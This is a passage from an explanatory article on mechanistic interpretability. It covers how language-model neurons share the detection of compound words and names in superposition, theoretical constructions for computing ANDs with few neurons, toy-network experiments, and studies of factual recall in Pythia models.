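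*Relating the Structure of Noise Correlations in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex* reports such an effect. When the weights took the noise into account, accuracy showed no sign of levelling off in populations of up to about 100 neurons. This doesn't show that the limit disappears, because other researchers had estimated that it might become visible only with several thousand neurons. Differences between neurons tuned to the same stimulus may also help overcome the limit, according to theoretical work described by Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013) in *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding*.

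Later layers of a language model learn their weights in training, so they need not weight the neurons equally. The plain sum of three neurons is a convenient test for researchers, but the model may combine its neurons more effectively.

### Fifty neurons for one person

In his interview with The Inside View, Nanda illustrated this with people instead of phrases. Models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, and a neuron reserved for a little-known person would be useless almost all the time. In his example, a model uses 50 neurons for the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Each neuron also fires for 100 other people, with a different 100 for each neuron.

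When one of the neurons fires, it adds one unit to the residual stream in the direction of each person it responds to. A mention of Yudkowsky activates all 50, so his direction receives 50 units, while the directions for the other 5,000 people these neurons respond to receive one unit each. Yudkowsky is therefore the only plausible answer, even though any single neuron could be responding to any of 101 people.

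This works even if the sets are chosen at random. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, for example, each person could be assigned 50 at random. If each neuron belongs to 101 people's sets, the layer has room for about 20,000 people. Yudkowsky would share an average of 0.25 neurons with each of the others, and probably only two or three people would share as many as four with him. Mentioning one of those people would add 4 to his direction, compared with 50 for mentioning Yudkowsky himself.

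With these numbers, the saving is modest, at about two people per neuron. Nanda also imagined a hundred "social security" neurons that each help detect a thousand other compound words, which would give about ten phrases per neuron. In general, the number of features per neuron is the number that each neuron helps detect divided by the number of neurons that each feature uses. Using more neurons per feature to make detection more reliable therefore leaves room for fewer features, unless each neuron helps detect more of them.

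### Alternating and simultaneous interference

A smaller version of Nanda's example shows what happens when two features occur together. Yudkowsky and the Eiffel Tower each have two neurons, one of which they share. The table gives the read-out for Yudkowsky (the amount the neurons add in his direction) and the result after a bias of −1 and a ReLU.

| Present in the text | Read-out for Yudkowsky | After bias and ReLU | Correct value |
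|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Yudkowsky | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, one feature is present and the other is absent, and the model has to avoid detecting the absent one. Nanda calls this problem alternating interference. The bias and ReLU solve it completely, because they only have to separate a low value from higher ones.

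The last row shows simultaneous interference, which occurs when both features are present. The result is 2, as if Yudkowsky were present at double strength. To correct this, the model has to treat inputs 2 and 3 as the same while still treating 1 as different. A single ReLU can't do that, but ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x − 2) gives the right answer in all four rows. This correction requires an extra neuron.

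With more features, interference from several at once can also cause false detections. If two other features each share a neuron with Yudkowsky and both occur, they add 2 to the Yudkowsky read-out, the same amount that Yudkowsky alone produces.

Rare features seldom occur together. If two independent features each occur with probability p, exactly one is present with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are present with probability p². Nanda applies this in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* to two features that share a single direction, one positive and the other negative. When both occur, they cancel and leave no signal. If each is present 1% of the time, the arrangement is useful about 2% of the time and fails 0.01% of the time. At 0.1% each, it is useful about once in 500 inputs and fails once in a million.

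The benefit of representing a feature also shrinks in proportion to p. So as features get rarer, the harm from alternating interference falls at the same rate as the benefit, while the harm from simultaneous interference falls much faster. Gurnee and colleagues infer from this that simultaneous interference is the main factor in whether a model uses superposition.

Toy networks behave as this argument predicts. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on data in which certain features always occurred together, and on data in which at most one feature from a set could be active at a time. The networks tended to represent co-occurring features in directions at right angles to each other, so that they didn't interfere. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, especially in opposing directions, where an active feature makes the other's read-out negative and a ReLU sets it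 to zero. These networks were tiny, but the result suggests that training can determine which features share neurons instead of mixing them at random.

### Why phrases suit shared neurons

Two different two-token phrases can't end at the same token. If the current token is "security" and the previous one is "social", the current token can't also complete "blood pressure" or "prime factors". Simultaneous interference between two-token phrases is therefore impossible, however common the phrases are.

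"Lossless compression", which Nanda told The Inside View this would allow, is too strong a description of a whole layer. Alternating interference remains, so the model needs several neurons per phrase. Phrases of different lengths can also end at the same word, as "York City" and "New York City" do. A neuron in the group may also respond to something other than a phrase, such as the language or subject of the text. "Social security" and "this text is about government" will coincide far more often than independent features would, so sharing a neuron between them would cause more interference.

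Detection is also easier because a phrase is either present or absent, so the model only has to distinguish a high reading from a low one. A model that tracks a continuous quantity, such as an object's height, has to recover its value. If another feature adds up to 0.3 to the read-out, a reading of 0.3 could come from a small amount of the right feature or a large amount of the wrong one. A cut-off that removes the interference also removes the small true values.

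The evidence for this difference comes from toy models. Gurnee and colleagues note that the networks Elhage's group trained on continuous features rarely fitted more than five into two dimensions. Henighan and colleagues studied memorisation with binary features, and their networks fitted in many more with little loss of performance. But the memorised examples were also mutually exclusive, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the binary features or the mutual exclusivity made the difference.

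Finally, phrases have sharp boundaries. To detect "social security", a neuron needs only the current token and the previous token, which an attention head supplies. Both are unambiguous, so the weakest activation on the true phrase can be well above the strongest on a near miss. By contrast, detecting that a text is in French may require many small clues, some of which also occur in English text. French is also a yes-or-no property, but the model's evidence for it comes in degrees, so the model may treat the feature more like a continuous probability.

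This argument about sharp boundaries applies only to near misses. On ordinary text, a single neuron has no such gap, so the gap has to come from summing the group.

### Why a model may use more neurons than a classifier needs

A classifier only has to put each token on the right side of a cut-off. Suppose the activations of three neurons always add up to at least 6 on "social security" and never more than 5.5 on anything else. A cut-off of 5.75 would classify every token correctly, and a researcher might conclude that three neurons are enough.

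Detecting the compound word is harder for a later layer, because it reads the total from the residual stream, which many other components also write to. If they shift the read-out by up to 0.5 in either direction, the total for a true case can fall to 5.5 and the total for a false case can rise to 6, so the cut-off no longer separates them.

Using thirty neurons with different false alarms would be better than making the three neurons' output vectors ten times longer. Thirty neurons might raise the true total to 60 while the strongest false total is only 20. Longer vectors would widen the gap from 0.5 to 5, but the three neurons could then write as much as 55 in the "social security" direction when the text is "prime factors", and later layers would have to remove it.

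Larger groups can be more reliable even though each neuron has to serve more phrases and so gives more false alarms. In the base-rate example, each phrase had three neurons, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%. If every phrase uses six neurons instead, each neuron serves twice as many phrases and its false-alarm rate rises to about 2%. The chance that all six give a false alarm is 0.02⁶, or about one in 16 billion, compared with one in a million for the original three. This again assumes that the neurons' errors are independent. In a real layer, shared mistakes would eventually limit the gain, and neurons that fire more often would also cause more simultaneous interference with features other than phrases.

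In the near-miss test, dozens of neurons scored highly for each phrase, which is at least consistent with large groups. Gurnee and colleagues compare this pattern with toy networks in which each feature had one main neuron and a tail of less important ones. But some neurons in the tail may not help if they wrongly respond to the same ordinary text as the main neurons.

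## How a layer builds more detectors than it has neurons

In Nanda's example, each person had a group of 50 neurons and each neuron belonged to 101 people's groups, but he didn't explain how a layer could form these groups. A real layer can only form them through its input weights. This is harder for phrases, because each neuron also has to combine two words.

### An AND neuron for one phrase

Let x be 1 when the previous token is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 when the current token is "security". Gurnee and colleagues describe the simplest neuron that detects both together:

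a = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The neuron's activation is 1 on the full phrase and 0 on either word alone. Its output vector can then add any useful information about the phrase to the residual stream. For example, a neuron that detects "Eiffel Tower" might add the information that the text is about Paris.

A layer that used one such neuron per phrase would soon run out. A thousand inputs form 499,500 pairs, about 61 times the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B.

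### Random subsets that cover every pair

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of inputs with far fewer neurons than pairs. Their construction has three steps:

1. Connect each neuron to each input with probability p. A connection has weight 1, and all other weights are 0.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. Each neuron then outputs the number of its inputs that are active, minus one, or 0 if none are.
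3. To read out a pair, average the outputs of all neurons that connect to both of its inputs.

In a layer with 1,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and a connection probability of p = 0.1, each neuron connects to about 100 inputs, so it helps detect about 5,000 pairs. The chance that a neuron connects to both "social" and "security" is 0.1², so about 100 neurons help detect that pair. The same is true for each of the other 499,499 pairs. The table gives the read-out for "social security" when different inputs are active.

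| Active inputs | Average of the 100 neurons | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| social | 0 | 0 |
| social, security | 1 | 1 |
| social, factors | about 0.1 | 0 |
| prime, factors | about 0.01 | 0 |
| social, prime, factors | about 0.2 | 0 |
| social, security, factors | about 1.1 | 1 |

In the third row, "social" brings all 100 neurons to the point of firing. About ten of them also happen to connect to "factors", so those ten output 1. The other 90 output 0, which keeps the total low, as in the sum of three neurons.

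The 0.1 is an average, and some pairs will exceed it by chance. There are about 500 million ways to choose a pair and one unrelated input. If the connections are random, the highest read-out among these combinations should be about a third, which is still safely below a cut-off of 0.5.

Many active inputs are a more serious problem. Each unrelated input adds about 0.1 when "social" is active, so "social" and ten unrelated inputs give a read-out of about 1, the same as "social security" by itself. The construction therefore works only if few inputs are active at once. Token identities easily meet this condition, but a real residual stream also carries information about grammar, subject and much else.

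Longer phrases need a lower bias and more connections. To detect "New York City", each neuron needs a bias of −2 so that two of the three words alone can't activate it. With 10,000 neurons, the connection probability p has to rise to about 0.22 to keep 100 neurons per triple. When two of the three words are present, an unrelated input then adds about 0.22 to the read-out.

### What Hänni and colleagues proved

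The formal result concerns inputs that are either 0 or 1, with at most s of them active at once. The limit s stays fixed while the number of inputs, m, becomes large. Each input also arrives separately instead of sharing dimensions with others. Under these conditions, Hänni and colleagues set

p = log²m / √d

where d is the number of neurons. They then prove that the read-out of every pair differs from its correct value by at most

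O(log⁴m / √d)

except with negligible probability. The O means "up to a constant factor". To keep the error below ε, it is enough to have a number of neurons proportional to log⁸m / ε².

Increasing the number of inputs from a thousand to a million doubles its logarithm, so the required number of neurons grows 256-fold while the number of pairs grows a millionfold.

The guarantee is of little use at ordinary sizes, though. With natural logarithms and a constant factor of one, 1,000 inputs and an error of 0.1 would require about 520 million neurons, roughly a thousand times as many as one neuron per pair would take. The worked example needs far fewer because the proof is designed for very large m. The example also doesn't use the theorem's connection probability, which would be 0.48 for this layer.

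A language model's MLP layer reads from a residual stream in which the features already overlap. Suppose the stream has 512 dimensions, as in the smallest Pythia model, and 1,000 features have random directions in it. Each active feature changes the read-out of every other feature by about 0.044, up or down at random. A neuron that reads 100 features adds up 100 of these errors, which partly cancel to give a typical total of 0.44. This is large compared with the signal of 1 that the neuron needs to detect.

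Hänni and colleagues handle such inputs with more neurons. One of their theorems gives roughly √m neurons, ignoring logarithms, while the abstract gives m^(2/3). The noise estimate supports the larger figure for the random-subset construction. If the layer has d neurons and the stream has d dimensions, a neuron's noise is about √(pm/d). With p near 1/√d, this is below 1 only when d exceeds m^(2/3).

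Purely random weights also work, for example if every weight comes from a normal distribution and every bias is zero. To read out "social security", we add the outputs of the neurons whose weights for the two words have the same sign, and subtract the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only "social" is active, the two groups have the same average output, so the difference is about zero. If both words are active, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel, so the first group's average output is larger. Hänni and colleagues show that this works even when the inputs are in superposition and their number is a fixed power of d, such as d³.

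This makes it more plausible that trained networks compute this way, because training starts from random weights. It also weakens the evidence from probes. In a random layer, a probe can detect "social lap" as well as "social security", although the layer has learned neither phrase. This is a good reason to run the control with random pairs that Nanda thought Gurnee's team should have included.

However, reading a pair from random weights takes the whole layer, so a sum of three neurons is much harder to explain that way. Hänni and colleagues expect networks that use superposition heavily to have few features confined to one neuron or a handful. Their constructions therefore don't predict that three neurons would be enough to detect "social security". The three may be the most useful neurons in a much larger group.

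### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

With clean inputs, the random-subset construction computes every pair, so the layer's weights don't specify which pairs matter. A language model needs particular pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and its weights have to specify them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses this requirement to derive a lower bound on the size of the network.

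Their argument counts possible tasks. Each task is an ordered list of m′ pairs whose ANDs the network has to compute. Two different lists require different outputs, so the same weights can't serve both. There must be at least as many possible settings of the weights as there are lists, which means the weights need at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If a layer has n neurons and its weights form an n × n matrix with a constant number of bits per weight, then n² must be at least of this order, so

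n ≥ c · √(m′ log m′)

for some constant c. Turned around, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n² / log n such features. The bound doesn't depend on the nonlinearity, and a version of it also covers networks that make mistakes on some inputs.

The same argument applies to Pythia 1B. Picking out one phrase among the 2.5 billion possible token pairs takes about 31 bits. An MLP layer in this model has two matrices of 2,048 × 8,192 weights, about 33.6 million in total. If each weight carries eight bits of usable information, the layer can specify at most 8.6 million phrases, about 1,050 per neuron. The real number must be much lower, since the weights are also used for other things, but the limit still allows a large pseudo-vocabulary.

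Storing features takes fewer dimensions than computing them takes neurons, because storage requires no such list. Random directions can represent any set of features as long as few are active at once, and the number of dimensions needs to grow only with log m′. For a million features, with constant factors of one, this gives about 14 dimensions for storage and at least 3,700 neurons for computation. These sizes aren't realistic, but they show how much the two growth rates differ.

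Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their lower bound. It computes any chosen list of m′ pairs without error, using on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons and a constant number of layers. Their main proof allows two active inputs. The network can handle more, but its size grows exponentially with the number active at once.

The lower bound doesn't apply to the random-subset construction, whose number of neurons depends only on the logarithm of m, because the construction's matrices aren't square. In the worked example, each neuron has a weight for all 1,000 inputs, and the read-outs for 499,500 pairs use about 50 million connections. Any selection of particular pairs happens in the read-out, which the theorem doesn't count as part of the layer. Adler and Shavit require inputs, neurons and outputs all to be in superposition, which is closer to how a transformer works.

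Hänni's group gives each input a random set of neurons and detects a pair of inputs using the neurons their sets share. For most phrases, Adler and Shavit instead give each output its own random set of neurons, which they call an output channel, and connect both of the phrase's words to it.

Suppose a layer of 10,000 neurons has to detect 100,000 two-word phrases built from 50,000 words, so each word appears in four phrases on average. If each phrase is assigned 30 random neurons, a word connects to about 120 neurons, or 1.2% of the layer. When "social" occurs with an unrelated word, only about 1.2% of the "social security" neurons also connect to that word, so the false read-out is about 0.012, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example.

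Output channels work less well for words that appear in many phrases, because each such word connects to much of the layer. Adler and Shavit switch methods when an input appears in more than m′^(1/4) outputs, or about 32 for a million phrases. "Social" and "New" could easily exceed this, so they would get reusable sets like those of Hänni's group. Pairs of a common word and a rare one need a third method.

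When a network chains several such layers, small errors in one layer become input noise in the next. Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers between the AND layers, which lets a deep network of width d imitate circuits of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit get close to d² in their setting. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring logarithms, that is the difference between a million features and a hundred million. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this gap to the thresholding after each stage in Adler and Shavit's network, which removes small errors completely. There may be more to it, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the choice between approximate and exact read-outs can't by itself explain the differences among published bounds.

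### What small networks learn when trained on the task

In an early example of shared computation, Elhage's group trained a network to output the absolute values of many signed inputs. Computing each value separately would take two ReLUs per input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the trained network shared neurons among features when the inputs were sparse, and that a ReLU at the output removed the negative interference.

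*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) tested the AND task directly. The main experiments used 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. A second set of weights read out the result for each pair. Since almost all pairs are inactive in any example, Newgas weighted the training so that pairs with zero, one and two active members counted equally.

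Each neuron in the networks had a substantial weight for every input, so the networks did not learn the sparse theoretical construction. These weights took only two values, one positive and one negative, typically 0.1 for about three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

For any pair of inputs, the 1,000 neurons fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. About 560 neurons have the positive weight for both inputs, two classes totaling about 380 have one weight of each sign, and about 60 have the negative weight for both. The table shows the output of the neurons in each class with a bias of 0.05, ignoring all other inputs.

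| Active inputs | Weights 0.1, 0.1 | Weights 0.1, −0.25 | Weights −0.25, 0.1 | Weights −0.25, −0.25 | Read-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The read-out adds the average outputs of the first and last classes, subtracts those of the two middle classes and multiplies the result by four. Every neuron contributes to the read-out for every pair. This was still true when the layer had 4,950 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own.

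Newgas attributes the preference for dense weights to averaging. More connections make each neuron noisier, but they also give the read-out more neurons to average over. In Newgas's approximation, the variance of the read-out shrinks as 1/d for the dense circuit and only as 1/√d for the sparse one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

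The variance argument probably doesn't explain these networks. It favours the dense circuit when s is small compared with √d / log²m, which is about 1.5 for 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, but the experiments used s = 3. At this size, the theoretical formula also gives p = 0.67, so even the sparse construction would connect each neuron to about two-thirds of the inputs.

A more likely explanation is that the learned weights have mixed signs and average close to zero, so unrelated inputs partly cancel. In the theoretical construction, an unrelated input can only raise a neuron's activation.

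The learned circuit more closely resembles the random network that Hänni and colleagues analysed. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the read-out, the read-out weights formed a similar pattern. Learning the two-valued weights reduced the error only by a constant factor. With ten or more active inputs, the networks began to fail, and some added the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

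Newgas's networks had clean inputs and a separate read-out for every pair, whereas a real layer has a noisy residual stream and limited output. They also had to compute all pairs, but only a small fraction of token pairs are phrases. A task with a few chosen pairs may favour a sparser solution. According to Adler and Shavit, *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) found output channels in small networks after ordinary training. So the theoretical constructions have some experimental support, but the form a network learns depends on its task.

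It also depends on how training measures error, as a dispute over another toy network shows. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the term "compressed computation" for a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. Its example network had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. The trained network had a lower error than a naive solution that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

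In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the improvement to an unintended feature of the design. The network's residual stream mixed the inputs slightly, which changed the task the network was learning. The improvement grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when they removed it. The network had used its neurons to exploit the mixing rather than to compute 100 functions.

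*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then changed the training objective from squared errors to fourth powers. Suppose a network can either compute 50 functions perfectly and make an error of 1 on each of the others, or share its neurons and make an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 for the first option and 64 for the second, so training would favour ignoring half the functions. With fourth powers, the totals are 50 and 41, and sharing wins. (The errors are invented.)

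The trained networks behaved accordingly. With fourth powers, they learned all 100 functions about equally well, and even an improved version of the naive solution had about 26 times as much loss. Fifty neurons can therefore work together to compute 100 functions, but a shortage of neurons may not be enough to make a network learn to do this. Language models train on a third objective, the error of their token predictions, so the toy results don't settle what language models learn.

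### Weights and biases in Pythia

The toy networks give a reason to look for traces of shared computation in a real model's weights. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each Pythia neuron's bias by the length of its input weight vector. They found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers combined large input weights with negative biases, a pattern that was much weaker in later layers. They took this as a sign that early layers use substantially more superposition. The compound-word neurons they plotted in Pythia 1B are in the first quarter of its layers.

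Their prediction came from extending the pentagon arrangement to n mutually exclusive features, which the network has to recover exactly. Place their directions at equal angles around a circle of radius α. When feature i is active, the read-out for feature j before the bias is

α² cos(2π|i − j| / n)

The correct feature needs a final value of 1, so α² + b = 1. All other features need 0 after the ReLU. The nearest neighbours interfere most, so it is enough that α² cos(2π/n) + b = 0. Solving these two equations gives

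α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n))

b = −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))

| | n = 5 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between neighbours | 72° | 3.6° |
| Length of the weight vector, α | 1.20 | 22.5 |
| Bias, b | −0.447 | −505.8 |
| Product, b · α | −0.538 | −11,386 |

With 100 features, neighbouring directions are almost identical, so the network needs very long vectors to separate their outputs by 1. Before the bias, the correct feature gives 506.8 and its neighbours give 505.8. The network then needs a very negative bias to remove everything except the correct feature. Crowding would therefore lead to large weights and negative biases.

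The formula that Gurnee and colleagues print for the product appears to be wrong. They give cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1), which is the bias alone. Multiplying by α gives

b · α = −cos(2π/n) / (1 − cos(2π/n))^(3/2)

The mistake doesn't affect their qualitative prediction, because both expressions become more negative as n increases. But for large n, the bias grows as n² and the product as n³.

A more important limitation, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, is that the construction has as many neurons as features, with one ReLU for each feature. Only the two-dimensional space that the neurons read from is in superposition, so the circle models a crowded residual stream, not a crowded MLP layer. They expect similar weights when there are fewer neurons than features, and suggest that crowding in the stream may occur together with crowding among neurons, but the construction doesn't show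 either.

Large weights and negative biases can also arise without superposition. The neuron ReLU(x + y − 1) has a negative bias even if it detects only "social security". Multiplying its weights and bias by ten makes their product a hundred times more negative, but the layer's effect stays the same if the neuron's output vector is divided by ten. The same is approximately true of a GeLU when its inputs are large. Early layers might therefore stand out partly because they contain many AND neurons, whether or not those neurons are shared.

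Comparing these layers with layer 0 would partly test this explanation. In Pythia, neurons in layer 0 can't combine two tokens, so if they have the same weights and biases as those in layers 1 to 3, detecting phrases can't be the whole cause. Dividing the bias by the length of the weight vector, instead of multiplying them, would also remove the effect of rescaling.

Ordinary weights and biases in the later layers don't rule out superposition there. The random networks of Hänni and colleagues compute far more ANDs than they have neurons, even though every bias is zero. Gurnee and colleagues also accept that some ways of sharing neurons might barely affect these statistics, especially for features that are less sharply defined or less mutually exclusive than phrases.

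## Which other features are spread over neurons

"Social security" suits shared neurons because it is rare, either present or absent, and confined to two neighbouring tokens. Many other features lack at least one of these properties. The language of a text, for example, usually stays the same for thousands of tokens. A person's name works much like a compound word, but the model also has to retrieve a fact to answer a question about that person. Some properties that matter to people, such as whether a statement is true, may not correspond to any one feature in the model.

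### Context features

Gurnee and colleagues expected features such as "this text is in French" to have neurons of their own. They call these context features because such features describe most of the tokens in a passage. They tested for nine languages in the proceedings of the European Parliament, nine programming languages, and nine sources of text within the Pile, such as US patents.

They averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in each passage and trained the probes on these averages. A high average in French text could come from a neuron that fires only on French nouns, so they then checked the activations token by token. They found neurons that fired almost exclusively in one context. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, for example, fires on "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Later layers could use such a neuron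 to resolve the meaning of an ambiguous token.

To test whether the models use these neurons, the researchers fixed one neuron at zero on every token and measured the change in the model's prediction error, or loss. This raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on text in other contexts barely changed.

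Deleting a neuron that fires only on French can have little effect if other neurons carry the same information, so the smaller effect in the larger model doesn't mean that its French neuron is less specialised. Deleting the best ten French neurons together would help to test for this redundancy. If they carry the same information, deleting all ten should do much more damage than the ten separate deletions added together.

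It makes sense for a model to have a separate neuron for French because the language of a text affects the prediction of almost every token, so even a little interference would make many predictions worse. Unlike a two-token phrase, French can also occur together with almost any other feature of its kind, such as the subject of the text. If French shared a neuron with such features, they would often be active at the same time and interfere with each other.

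But even an important feature may not get a neuron to itself. Gurnee and colleagues point out that even a common feature has rare features that almost never occur with it, and sharing a neuron with one of those does little harm. They imagine 100 neurons that each detect one property of Python code and one property of romance novels. Few texts are both, so a separate signal for "this is Python" would show which of the two properties each active neuron had detected. The 100 neurons could then detect 200 features, with only one neuron detecting each feature.

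This possibility makes it hard to prove that the French neuron is dedicated to French. It fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside code comments, but these exceptions make sense. An unrelated rare feature would be a bigger problem and much harder to find. If the French neuron also fires on a phrase that occurs once in ten million tokens, a random sample of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of missing it.

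### How Pythia retrieves an athlete's sport

Names pose the same problem as compound words, because "Michael" and "Jordan" each belong to many people but together usually identify one. In Fact Finding (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind investigated how Pythia 2.8B maps an athlete's name to a sport, hoping to explain the computation neuron by neuron.

They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt gave one example about golf and then a sentence such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among three sports would be right about a third of the time.

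The team then removed or simplified parts of the model and measured how often it still picked the correct sport. Random guessing would be correct about 33% of the time.

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100%, because of the selection |
| Layers from 16 onward replaced by a linear read-out | 98% |
| The same read-out applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| No earlier context, and no attention from layer 2 onward | up to 94% |
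| The same, with the read-out after layer 6 | 85% |
| Two-token names, with a fixed vector for each name added together | 86% |

In the last version, attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the first name to the surname's position, where the two vectors add up. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the sum into a vector from which a linear read-out can recover the person's sport.

The MLP layers are necessary because adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname can't identify people. Suppose the basketball score were such a sum. Then the scores for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If both real players scored highly, at least one of the swapped names would too.

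### Two failed explanations of the lookup

The simplest explanation that Google DeepMind tested was that many neurons work in parallel, each combining the first name and surname like the AND neuron described earlier. Each neuron's output would then supply everything the model has learned about that athlete. The team called this single-step detokenisation, and it failed three tests:

- The five MLP layers shouldn't need one another's outputs. But when the researchers replaced the signal from one MLP layer to another with its average, performance dropped significantly, especially for signals from layer 2.
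- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team chose nine facts about Michael Jordan and replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact said almost nothing about its effect on another. The only moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.
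- The neurons that feed the sport read-out should combine the two names themselves. In fact, much of the combination had already happened in earlier layers.

For the third test, the researchers measured a neuron's value for four kinds of name:

excess = (Michael Jordan) − (other first name, Jordan) − (Michael, other surname) + (neither name)

If the neuron only adds up evidence from the two names, the excess is zero. An AND neuron has values of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so its excess is 1. The team compared the excess before and after each neuron's GeLU. The GeLU typically accounted for only about 23% of it, and the rest was already present in the neuron's input. The researchers acknowledged that this measurement was complicated and involved many subjective choices, but it agrees with the first test.

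They also tested an explanation called hash and lookup. The first few layers would scramble each name into a vector nearly at right angles to those of all other names, even ones that share a first name or surname, and later layers would look up the scrambled name. Pure scrambling would treat famous and unknown names alike, but the MLP outputs were larger for known names. It would also make the sport undetectable until the lookup began, but a probe's accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a significant jump between layers 4 and 5.

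Some scrambling seems to happen. The team used the Michael Duncan comparison to measure how far each layer's output departs from a simple sum of the two names. Most MLP outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing that structure completely. The early layers could therefore both scramble names and store some facts. The researchers found this mixed explanation extremely hard to test because it makes few definite predictions.

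### The baseball neuron

This computation was mostly spread over many neurons, but neuron 6045 in layer 5 stood out. When one baseball player and one other athlete were picked at random, its activation was higher for the baseball player 89.3% of the time.

When Google DeepMind replaced the neuron's activation with its average, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284, so the probability of the correct answer fell from roughly 85% to 75%. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559 and lowered the probability to about 57%. The neuron therefore matters a lot, but the model can usually still answer correctly without it.

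The neuron's role is partly to strengthen a baseball signal from earlier layers. Its input and output weights point in somewhat similar directions, with a cosine of 0.456. Removing three directions associated with that signal from its input weights lowered its ranking score only from 88.7% to 83%, so it must also use other information about the names.

The neuron is probably polysemantic. On Wikipedia text, it fired on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A test that used only athletes' names would have missed this, just as the near-miss test missed "prime factors".

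The researchers concluded that they had mostly failed to explain how the layers compute the sport. Nanda, who led the work, later judged the results fairly negative and took them as a reason to try other approaches, such as transcoders. The team advised studying the information these layers produce and leaving the lookup unexplained.

The study doesn't show that names are harder to detect than compound words. It targeted each athlete's sport, which hundreds of athletes share, and didn't test whether a few neurons can together reliably detect "Michael Jordan". It also doesn't establish superposition on its own, because the five MLP layers contain 51,200 neurons, far more than the 1,500 facts in the experiment, although the model must use those neurons for much else.

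### Adding up different kinds of evidence

The MLP layers produce information about the athlete at the surname, but the model gives its answer several tokens later. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) finds that this later stage is also a sum. The researchers worked mainly with Pythia 2.8B and split the logit of each possible answer into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers. Logits are the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities.

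For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of related words, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from "country" and raise the scores of many countries. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Contribution from | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

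Neither contribution is enough to determine the answer by itself, but "Italy" is the only answer whose score is raised by both. Some heads read from both parts of the sentence, while the MLP layers at the last token raise the scores of many countries without favouring the correct one. The heads that read the subject contribute even when their information is irrelevant. For example, one still raises the score of "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan comes from.

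Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive when it meets three conditions. Several components independently raise the correct answer's score, their effects on other answers differ meaningfully, and together they favour the correct answer even where some would not do so alone. Their example is divisibility by 6. One component adds 1 for even numbers, another adds 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Six scores 0.5, while four and nine each score −0.5.

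Factual recall resembles the "social security" sum because the components make different errors and their correct signals add up. But the three neurons in that sum all fire on the same phrase, and one could probably replace another. The components in factual recall supply different evidence, so a second "country" head can't replace a "Colosseum" head. Their errors also make sense, since "Rome" is related to the Colosseum and Spain is a country, whereas most of the three neurons' errors, such as "prime factors", seem arbitrary.

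Adding different kinds of evidence doesn't require superposition. A model could have a dedicated component for every landmark and one for every type of question, and still need to add their outputs. The experiment also used a small, hand-written set of facts and mainly measured each component's direct effect on the answer, so it may have missed components that act through later layers.

### Building MLPs that store facts

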